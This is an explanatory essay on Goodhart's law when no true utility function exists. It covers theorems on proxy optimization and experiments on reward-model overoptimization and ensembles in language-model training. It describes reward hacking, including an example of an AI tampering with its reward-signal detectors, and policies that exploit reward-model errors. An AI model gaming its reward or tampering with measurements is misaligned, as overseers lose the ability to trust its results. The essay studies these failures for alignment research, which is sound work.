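How closely models must match to "broadly agree" seems to depend on what we need to know. In the days-off example, if we need the total benefit to within one day's value, models A and B stop agreeing at 10 days. If we only need to know whether another day would be an improvement, they agree up to 50 days. If we only need to know whether the result is better than having no extra days, they agree up to 100.

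The domain also depends on which models we accept. The previous section's reversed model, in which a person hates everything they seem to love, disagrees with the sensible model almost everywhere, so accepting it would leave almost no domain. Wrongly excluding a reasonable model would make the domain look larger than it is.

Strong optimization doesn't always lead outside the domain. Steiner gives the example of an AI trained to maximize its score in Breakout, an Atari game about knocking down bricks with a ball. The score is an imperfect proxy because bricks at the back are worth more, so the AI will tend to hit them first even if people would rather finish the round sooner. But the AI can become far better than any human without doing harm, because its actions can't affect anything outside the game. Steiner also contrasts tic-tac-toe with the galaxy. People can understand all of a small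 game and picture what they want from it, but they can understand only small parts of the galaxy. They apply simple preferences to those parts, and these preferences are almost bound to conflict. The danger therefore depends on how much of the world an AI can change as well as on how hard it optimizes.

*Goodhart: Endgame* denies that an "indescribable heavenworld" is hidden among the strange worlds outside the domain, as somebody who believes in V might hope. According to the post, we would find that the whole notion of human preferences had broken down there. A reader suggested that people implicitly trust their own future preferences in strange situations, since they have nothing else to rely on. Steiner replied that they shouldn't, at least if somebody had chosen the situations to make their judgments go wrong. An AI that maximizes a single model can end up choosing situations in much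 the same way. Steiner's position is easier to accept for a rearranged galaxy than for 60 days off, which the person could try for a year and then report on.

### Moral systems at the extremes

The idea that concepts can agree in ordinary cases and diverge at the extremes is older than Steiner's series. The blogger Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) illustrates it with strength and happiness. People with strong grips usually have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arm. Similarly, which countries rank as happiest depends on how happiness is measured. Scandinavian countries do best if you ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries if you ask how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries if you ask how meaningful their lives are.

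Alexander suggests that children learn the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. These cases don't determine whether happiness means satisfaction with one's life or positive emotion, so different children may learn different concepts. They could grow up agreeing about 99.9% of questions and never notice the difference. They would agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but might disagree about whether it is happier than Finland.

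Alexander describes moral systems as generalizations from shared cases too. Under nearly all of them, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. But taken to extremes, utilitarianism leads to filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality leads to spending all our time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing hymns. Alexander compares this to two train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. They share a track as far as West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one you are on until then, but after that they go to opposite ends of the region.

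Alexander doubts that strength is a good metaphor for this, and he seems right. If grip strength and arm strength follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, people whose grip is three standard deviations above average have arms that are, on average, 2.7 above. They are still very strong by either measure, so this is only the mild, regressional kind of divergence. But from a religious point of view, a universe of blissful nervous tissue is an abomination, not the second-best outcome. The moral case is closer to the example of the days off, where the best option under one model is among the worst under the other.

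The split also happens inside one person. Alexander describes wanting to follow both train lines at once, and therefore being repelled by either destination. One commenter questioned this, arguing that someone with no real moral system underneath should find the extreme outcomes acceptable enough, so the disgust suggests that some system is producing it. Another answered that people can have strong immediate reactions without a settled way of turning them into judgments. This seems right, because an outcome can horrify a person by badly violating one set of their principles, even if there is no fact about how they would weigh all their principles together.

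A further comment links the divergence to technology. Centuries ago, Jesuits and Confucians in China could roughly agree on what a prudent man was like, because few of their choices were extreme enough for their moralities to conflict. Later technologies created choices that were. On this account, people's principles may be no less compatible than before, but people can now act in situations where the incompatibility matters.

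### Model splintering

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2022) describe a closely related problem called model splintering, which happens when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the transition to another. Someone who thinks of all gases as ideal can talk about a litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure. In a more detailed theory, nitrogen and oxygen behave differently, so "a litre of gas" covers several distinct things. Value splintering happens when model splintering makes a goal or preference invalid. For example, people once cared about honour, but that concept has since split into several more specific ones. It isn't obvious how much an AI that had learned to value honour should value each of them.

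In one of Armstrong and Gorman's examples, an AI gets a reward for reducing the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere, as measured by detectors around the world. Lower readings normally mean less gas, but not if the AI tampers with its reward signal. Armstrong and Gorman note that people can describe this as a failure of the concept of measurement, or of the link between the gas and the reward, because most labels stand for collections of features that usually occur together. This is very close to Alexander's account of happiness. Steiner quotes Armstrong calling Goodhart's law "model splintering for values".

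A reader asked Armstrong and Gorman how splintering differs from problems machine-learning researchers already recognized, such as underspecification, where a training process could return many different predictors that do about equally well, and predictive multiplicity, where equally good models make conflicting predictions. These problems do seem closely related to splintering. But splintering, as Armstrong and Gorman define it, involves a change from one world-model to another, which Steiner's law doesn't require. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs. It could learn to use colour or shape, and both would work perfectly until it saw a white cat. The new case makes the two rules disagree, even though nobody has changed the classifier's concepts.

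### Different models or conflicting preferences?

A commenter on Steiner's fourth post suggested that almost all of it could do without the word "model". The commenter would say simply that a person has many preferences, which conflict more often in unfamiliar situations. In the trolley problem, for example, where diverting a runaway trolley would kill one person to save several, someone may prefer both not to kill people and to save lives. The commenter found this way of describing the conflict familiar, whereas the idea of a person's preferences fitting several models seemed slightly odd.

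Steiner was happy with the rephrasing but wouldn't have written the post that way, because people with very different views of the mind all talk about conflicting preferences. Steiner thought the commenter's comparison to subagents, meaning parts of a person with their own aims, was shallow. Several models also fit a thermostat, but they don't bargain with one another. A person facing the trolley problem doesn't settle it by agreeing to pull the lever one way for a while and then the other. People who talk about subagents usually have a couple of dozen fairly distinct ones in mind, while Steiner was imagining something like 10,000 mostly overlapping models. Some would contain subagents and others would describe only simple patterns.

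The commenter replied that Steiner was asking how an AI would model a person, while the commenter was asking how human motivation works. For the trolley problem, the two descriptions are nearly equivalent. They differ in the days-off example, because the person may feel no conflict. The person has liked every extra day off so far, and models A and B disagree only about a life the person has never considered.

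### From one person to many

The same reasoning applies to the values of different people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) asks why extremal Goodhart should separate AIs from humans without also separating humans from each other. Carlsmith's version of the argument isn't specific to AI. Once extreme optimization has broken the correlation between two slightly different utility functions, learning that an option is the best possible by one gives us no information about its value by the other. We should then expect its value by the other to be about that of an option drawn at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to most people.

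Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that losing just one part of it could make the future worthless. In one example, nobody gets bored, so people repeat a single ideal experience forever. In another, people have wonderful experiences but no contact with reality. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with such futures. By Yudkowsky's standard, giving those friends control of the universe might be about as bad as giving it to an AI that wanted only paperclips. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want to eliminate suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians want an empty one.

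Carlsmith calls the claim that people's values would converge with enough reflection a convenient empirical hypothesis that still needs a defence. His essay quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why an AI's values may go wrong. Contact with reality corrects false beliefs, but it doesn't correct values that fit a limited range of cases and fail on a wider one. This seems to apply equally to people.

Carlsmith then extends the argument to a single person over time. A person's values may change slightly when they read a book, fall in love or get indigestion. If every small difference is disastrous under extreme optimization, they can't trust even their future self with the universe. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion, and thinks a great many people would create a much better universe than one full of paperclips. The premises could be wrong in several ways, and the argument needs a much fuller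 account of when and why the correlation breaks down. If it doesn't break down much between humans, that would be some evidence about how badly it breaks down between humans and various kinds of AI.

Models A and B agree for the first 50 days that more time off is better, which is a good reason not to read the restated law as a claim that every difference between models is fatal. The point where they start to disagree depends on the shapes of the two functions, and whether an AI reaches that point depends on what it can change. The general argument for extremal Goodhart doesn't specify the shapes of the functions or what the AI can change.

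## Which mathematical results hold without a true utility function

Some theorems about over-optimization specify the functions involved and what the AI can change. Nearly all of them compare a proxy with true values, V, so it isn't obvious whether they are useful to someone who thinks V doesn't exist. One way to find out is to replace the proxy that the AI optimizes with one acceptable model, A, replace V with another, B, and check which proofs still hold.

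### Ignored features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of features that people want more of. Raising any feature uses some of a limited shared resource, and each feature has a lowest possible value. The AI gets a proxy that increases with some features and does not depend on the others.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and they value the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. But diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers leave them out of the proxy. If no feature can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two,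 for a total of about 14.1.

Their first theorem generalizes this. If the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could raise the proxy further by lowering that feature slightly and spending the freed resources on a feature in the proxy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar result from economics to AI. Holmström and Milgrom found in 1991 that employees shift their effort towards the tasks that others can measure.

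This proof uses only the proxy, the resource limit and the minimums, so the theorem holds even if V doesn't exist. V is needed only for the further claim that the final state is bad.

The proof works only if lowering one feature frees resources for another, so the model rules out features that support each other. For example, if tired staff produce less, an AI that maximizes output has a reason to let them rest, even if its proxy doesn't include rest. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* complained that this condition also rules out gains in efficiency, such as sleeping in your bed instead of on the floor. That is slightly overstated, because a world that isn't yet using all its resources can improve in every respect.

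### When the final state is bad

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem uses a condition that Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), calls Compactness. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually exceed the resource limit or push utility below any level you choose. Given Compactness, maximizing the proxy eventually makes utility as low as you like, provided that some ignored feature can fall far enough.

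Neth tests this on a world with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True utility is x + y, but y, which represents beauty, is hard to measure, so the AI maximizes x alone. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3). The AI reduces y to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19, so x is about 4.25 and utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the AI ends at the same point, but utility rises from 4 to about 4.25.

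Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether the AI leaves things worse than it found them. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower bound. For example, we can use an S-shaped curve to rescale x + y to between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness then fails, but the AI does exactly what it did before, and the result is still worse than (3, 3).

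Neth proposes two other conditions. They also differ in how much the utility function has to settle.

| Condition | What it requires | Result of maximizing the proxy | What the utility function must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | No direction of change stays both affordable and above a given utility forever | Utility falls below any chosen level, if some ignored feature can fall far enough | How large the differences between states are, relative to each other |
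| Minimal Balance | Every best possible state has some ignored feature above its minimum | The AI misses the best state | Only which states are best |
| Actual Balance | Some ignored feature starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start | The AI leaves the world worse than it started | An ordering of states, which may be incomplete |

Minimal Balance holds in the example wherever the world starts, because the best state is at about (3.32, 3.32). Actual Balance holds if the world starts at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails if the world starts at (2, 2). Neth argues that Actual Balance is often plausible in real life. A university department might accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance.

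Actual Balance is the condition that works best without V. Model B only has to rank the start above every state in which the ignored feature is at its minimum. It doesn't have to produce numbers, and it can leave the states in between unranked. A group of models can also share one ordering, in which a state is better than another only if every model in the group rates it higher. This ordering will leave many pairs of states unranked, but if every model rates (3, 3) above any world without beauty, the AI has made things worse according to all of them.

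That group can't include A, because x has risen from 3 to 4.25 and A gives this outcome its highest score. With a true utility function, we could say that A was wrong. Without one, the theorem shows only that the other models give a low score to the outcome A scores highest. Likewise, an AI that maximized y alone would finish at (0, 4.25), which gets A's lowest possible score.

Neth is clear that these results concern the long run. They don't establish how soon the harm begins or whether the AI will do some good first.

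### How much the models can share

The example can be taken further than Neth takes it. Suppose A assigns value only to x, B assigns value only to y, and the AI follows a unanimity rule, under which no acceptable model's score may fall below its level at the default, (3, 3). The default uses 16 of the 20 available units, so the AI can raise x without lowering y until 2^x = 12, when x is log2(12), or about 3.58. The rule stops the AI there, because raising x further would lower y. The gain in x is 0.58, slightly less than half of the 1.25 the AI would have gained by optimizing for A alone.

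If B values x + y instead, the AI can go further, trading y for x until it reaches (4, 2), where B's total is back to 6. Going beyond that point is much worse for B, because gaining the last 0.25 of x means giving up both remaining units of y.

Acceptable models of one person will probably differ in the weights they give features more often than they ignore a feature. Neth points out that the theorem about ignored features doesn't cover such proxies. Optimizing them can still cause similar harm. If A's utility function is x + wy, where w is the weight on beauty, the AI chooses the state in which 2^y = w × 2^x, as long as that keeps y above zero. When w is 1/4, this is again (4, 2), which is as good as the start according to B. The result is worse than the start according to B if w is smaller, and better if w is between 1/4 and 1. So these two models can disagree by up to a factor of four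 about the importance of beauty without optimizing one doing any harm according to the other.

In other set-ups, small errors in the proxy matter more. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, or go on to a terminal goal worth a large amount, M. After reaching the terminal goal, it must spend a very long time in a state worth nothing. The true reward for the instrumental goal is −1, but if the proxy reward is M/20, an agent maximizing the proxy does best by staying there permanently. The proof only compares two reward functions, so it holds even if neither is the true one. For example, two models of a saver's values might differ only in whether having savings is slightly good in itself. An AI that followed the model that gives savings this extra value might never let the saver spend anything.

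One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's more hopeful results loses most of its value without V. They define a feature's sensitivity as how much utility it adds per unit of resources. Under Compactness and some further assumptions, the world converges on the best state if people keep giving the AI a new proxy made of the most and least sensitive features, while the AI holds all the others fixed. But sensitivity depends on the utility function, so the procedure finds the best state according to whichever model we choose and doesn't help us choose between models. For example, it leads to (3.32, 3.32) if we calculate sensitivities from x + y, and to (4, 2) if we use x + y/4.

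### Heavy tails and staying close to the start

A different group of results describes the proxy as V plus an error. Replacing V with B gives

A = B + Δ

where Δ is the difference between the two models' ratings. How much optimization we can tolerate depends largely on how often Δ is enormous.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this for language models. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they commonly add a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. They hope that the scores will be reliable as long as the trained model stays close to where it started. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

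KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log(P(s)/Q(s))

where Q(s) is the probability that the original model produces output s, and P(s) is the probability that the trained model does.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a penalty on KL divergence can fail if the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, no matter how tight the limit on KL divergence is, some policy stays within it and gets an arbitrarily high average score.

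Suppose the original model has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that does so once in a hundred outputs adds at least about 10 to the average score, and its KL divergence is only about 0.15. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs also adds at least about 10, but its divergence is about 0.0003. The same gain therefore takes less divergence when it comes from rarer, higher scores. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), either policy would have a divergence of about 10.

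For two models of a person, this means that if Δ has a heavy tail and B doesn't, an AI can behave almost exactly as it did originally and get an extremely high rating from A, while its rating from B doesn't improve. The proof doesn't require B to be true or assume that Δ is unrelated to B. It shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that whether an AI ends up with one depends on how training goes.

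*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting Rényi divergence instead, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. One version is log Σ P(s)²/Q(s). By this measure the two policies have divergences of about 11.5 and 18.4, so the policy that goes further out now has the larger divergence. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the average score can rise, for a family of heavy tails somewhat lighter than the one in this example.

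The theorem limits A's score, which the AI is optimizing, but this doesn't by itself protect B. The inequality holds for any policy and any rating with suitable tails, so we can apply it to B's ratings with the sign reversed to get a limit on how far they can fall. That limit doesn't shrink to zero as the permitted divergence does, so it still allows some harm to B.

### Light tails and the independence assumption

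The results are much more encouraging if the error has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if, in addition, V has no upper limit and the error is independent of V, relaxing the KL penalty makes expected V grow without limit. Independence offers some protection even when the tail is heavy. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes an exercise to prove that options selected for a high proxy score are then no worse on average than random ones.

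Options selected strictly by a proxy may be worse than options selected less strictly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates when strict selection starts to backfire if the goal has a limited range and the error has a heavy, power-law tail. With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

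But the difference between two models' ratings, Δ, is not independent of either rating. In the previous section, each rating was the sum of a shared part, S, and the model's own part, D(A) or D(B), so Δ = D(A) − D(B). A larger D(B) raises B's rating and lowers Δ. We therefore can't directly apply the theorems that assume independence.

If all the parts follow bell curves, this does no harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* works out the case in which the error and the goal are correlated. Applied to two models, its formula implies that when we select options with very high ratings from model A, model B's expected rating is about A's rating multiplied by Cov(A, B)/Var(A), the covariance of the two ratings divided by the variance of A's. B's expected rating therefore keeps rising as long as the two models are positively correlated.

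With other kinds of dependence, light tails are not enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, B's ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The models agree exactly on every option that B rates above 1 or below −1. For options in between, Δ follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2. Neither tail is heavy, and A isn't biased. Yet nearly all the options with extremely high ratings from A have B ratings between −1 and 1, so selecting more strictly eventually stops raising the average B rating. Kwa and colleagues say that this average tends to 0. It should tend to 1, because options near the top of the middle range need a slightly smaller Δ to get a very high rating from A.

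El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that stricter selection can lower the expected value of the goal without limit. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance whatever the value of the goal, but its tail is heavier when that value is lower. For two models of human values, A and B, this would mean that A's most extreme overestimates, by B's standards, are of the things B rates lowest. The utilitarian and religious moralities that Scott Alexander compares may fit this pattern.

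*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* describes a case that reverses the usual advice that lighter tails are safer. The proxy's error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is near its minimum of zero. Optimizing the proxy drives the goal to that minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. We therefore can't judge the danger from the heaviness of the tail without also knowing which options have the large errors.

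### Two models of one user

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a disagreement between two models of the same person. A program recommends content to a user over 100 rounds, and the user responds by asking for more or less of some quality. The user's current preference is a mixture of a fixed preference and everything they have seen so far. One model gives the fixed preference a weight of 50, so recommendations change what the user wants slowly. The other gives it a weight of 5, so the user is much more suggestible.

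El-Mhamdi and Hoang's comparison of two models doesn't depend on the second being the truth, although they treat it that way. They generated 100,000 programs that differed in how sharply they responded to the user. The two models' ratings of these programs had a correlation of 0.8. The program rated highest by the first model scored 61,099 on that model but only 986 on the second, where the highest score was 56,539.

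The scoring rule exaggerates the effect. A program can earn up to 100,000 points in a single round if its recommendation almost exactly matches what the user wants at that moment, so a top score might come from one lucky round. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems. The simulation does show that a correlation of 0.8 guarantees little about the very best options.

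Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They used one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 replies from a chat model, and the scores looked close to a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores and found some, but the chat model was so unlikely to write them that making the best one 1% of its output would require about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Over-optimization still occurs in experiments with reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and value causes it.

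They had to guess the tail of the error from the tail of the score because nobody can sample V. With two explicit models that share a scale, we could measure Δ directly, including how it varies with B's rating, though the sample might miss the rare outputs that matter most.

### How much one model must know about another

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain about the true reward function before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. They treat the true function as a random draw. Nothing in the proof requires the function drawn to be the true one, so it could equally be B. The result is

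information ≥ (1/p) × d

where p is the best chance, on average, that a capable agent would have of bringing about any particular outcome. The other factor, d, is a KL divergence that grows as the required standard of safety moves further above the result of maximizing an unrelated function.

If the required score is 0.5, an unrelated function would score about 0.01, and p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, or only about 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive, though, because they define an outcome as a whole future history. Describing one might take terabytes, and a designer might have to specify millions or billions of them in case most were unattainable.

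The theorem assumes that the ratings of different outcomes are independent, so knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with identical ratings, but they still assume the clusters are independent of one another. Independence poorly describes acceptable models of one person's values, which rate new situations partly by their resemblance to familiar ones. We therefore can't infer much from the bound about how far two such models will diverge.

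Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits of information are allowed, optimizing some proxy within that limit to some limited degree does better than a policy chosen in ignorance. The theorem doesn't specify the right degree of optimization.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that the harmful kind of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default. The theorems don't establish that it is the default, since they show that optimization can be harmful or harmless depending on the tails and the dependence. We can sometimes calculate the breaking point when we have both models, but not when one is an acceptable model that nobody has written down. In Neth's world, for example, optimizing x + y starts to lose value under the other model when x passes 4.

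## What experiments with reward models show

Experiments with reward models are the closest thing so far to a direct test of Relative Goodhart. Researchers can train dozens of reward models on the same human judgments, optimize a language model against one of them, and check how the others score the result. Each reward model scores a text with a single number, so the models' scores are much easier to compare than full accounts of somebody's values.

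### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far they could optimize against a reward model before the results got worse. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It scored pairs of answers from a language model, and they labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

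The researchers optimized each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is the output. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers with higher proxy scores. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Simple formulas fit the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gain in gold score is

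best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Suppose the peak came at the best of 32 answers. The best of about 60,000 would then be no better than an answer taken at random. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

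Larger proxy reward models and more training data both reduced over-optimization, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

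If the proxy score were just the gold score plus bell-curve noise, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would reward length even where it no longer helps.

This experiment compares one model of human preferences with another, as the restated law requires, without using any person's true values. But the proxies were trained on the gold model's scores, so a large enough proxy with enough data should end up agreeing with the gold model. Two acceptable models of a person's values needn't be related in this way.

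### Models that match until somebody optimizes one

Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training with human feedback, describes an experiment in which Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. Anthropic then optimized a language model against one reward model and scored the results with both. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point.

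Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, suspected that this understated the problem, because Anthropic's two models were pretrained on the same data. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data. This gave them 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully to users, and writing summaries that stick to the facts.

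The 25 models were nearly indistinguishable on test data like the training data. The largest models for scoring Reddit summaries predicted the human choice 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Eisenstein and colleagues then used each model to pick the best of n summaries and scored its choice with the others. The average scores with the largest models were as follows.

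| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

About a quarter of the improvement disappears when a model with different pretraining does the scoring. This fraction is almost the same for 4, 16 and 64 summaries, as regressional Goodhart predicts for normal distributions. However, the models' highest-scoring summaries differ more often as the number of summaries grows. With 64 summaries, two models with different pretraining pick the same one only 26% of the time, although each still gives the other's choice a good score.

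Reinforcement learning moves the language model much further from its starting point, and the reward models disagree more. As training went on, their rankings of the same summaries became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a judge, and in some runs its score fell while the optimized score rose. The general reason, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made and still be unreliable on the outputs that optimization favors.

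### Optimizing several models at once

If reward models trained with different seeds make different mistakes, optimizing several of them together should help. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and most of the proxies had 44 million. The five members learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In one version, Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

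The experiments tested three ways of combining five scores into one: taking the mean, taking the lowest score (worst-case optimization), and taking the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no over-optimization, but the plain mean over-optimized when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with optimizing a single reward model.

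In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large, and it lowered the gold score considerably. Coste and colleagues also measured disagreement among the five ensemble members by the variance of their scores. With noisy labels, this variance grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy was optimized for the mean score, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. This fits Steiner's point that optimizing a score tends to select options on which models disagree.

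Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human judgments. They tested ensembles of five reward models that shared a pretraining run, as in Coste's experiment, and ensembles of five that were pretrained separately. The table gives the larger judge's scores for assistant replies after reinforcement learning against the mean of the smallest reward models. A lower penalty allows more optimization.

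| Weight of the KL penalty | One reward model | Five with shared pretraining | Five with separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Ensembles make little difference when the penalty is strong. As it weakens, they delay the decline and make it smaller, and ensembles of separately pretrained models help most. With larger reward models, this judge's scores did not decline at all for the separately pretrained ensembles. But the judge was trained on the same human judgments as the reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a different language model as the judge, one not trained on those judgments, they found more over-optimization. The amount of over-optimization measured therefore depends partly on which model does the judging, as one would expect if Goodhart's law is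 about disagreement between models.

The cautious rules did not clearly beat the mean here. In the best-of-64 test on Reddit summaries, the largest single reward models chose a summary that beat the original model's 85.3% of the time. Using the mean score of five separately pretrained models raised this to 90.0%, while using their lowest score, the more cautious rule, raised it to 88.3%.

The main drawback of an ensemble is computational, since someone has to train five reward models, keep them in memory and run them all on every answer. Coste and colleagues consider the added computation relatively small when the members share a pretrained network, and four members did about as well as five. Pretraining each member separately works better but requires five pretraining runs. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024)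 looks for a way to measure uncertainty without an ensemble because of this overhead. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need less computation, such as one network with several output layers, or several models whose parameters are averaged into one. The members of these ensembles share more, which reduces computation but probably also makes their mistakes more alike.

### Errors that every member shares

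Ensembles do not correct mistakes that all their members make, and Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes. In the assistant data, about 8% of replies were lists, among both those annotators preferred and those they rejected. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the model's replies were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because summaries with fewer claims contain fewer false ones.

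All five members gave these outputs high scores, so neither the lowest score nor the variance could reveal a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the cases that were hard to classify in training, but underestimate it far from those cases, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone can never reveal such an error. Suppose member i's score is the answer's true quality q plus an error e(i). For any quantity h that varies from answer to answer,

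q + e(i) = (q + h) + (e(i) − h)

We can't tell from an ensemble's scores alone whether its reward models share an error or are measuring a real difference in quality. If every model gives lists two extra points, for example, lists may be overrated or may really be two points better. We need a judgment from outside the ensemble to tell which.

Here q stands in for V, but the result is still useful without that assumption. The error in the list example is a disagreement between the five reward models and another acceptable model of the reader, such as one in which people find constant lists tiresome. Agreement within an ensemble doesn't show that all acceptable models agree, because the ensemble may leave out an acceptable model that disagrees.

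A natural response is to use models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On the 319 questions out of 1,000 where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of similar ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as

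k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise it above about 2.6. The figure was similar, at 2.0, when the models chose between pairs of answers, which is what reward models do. Kohli studied judging without any optimization, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens once a language model is searching for the errors these judges share.

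*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a language model on school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four models from different developers as the reward. One of the four is the model being trained. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but the outcome was much the same.

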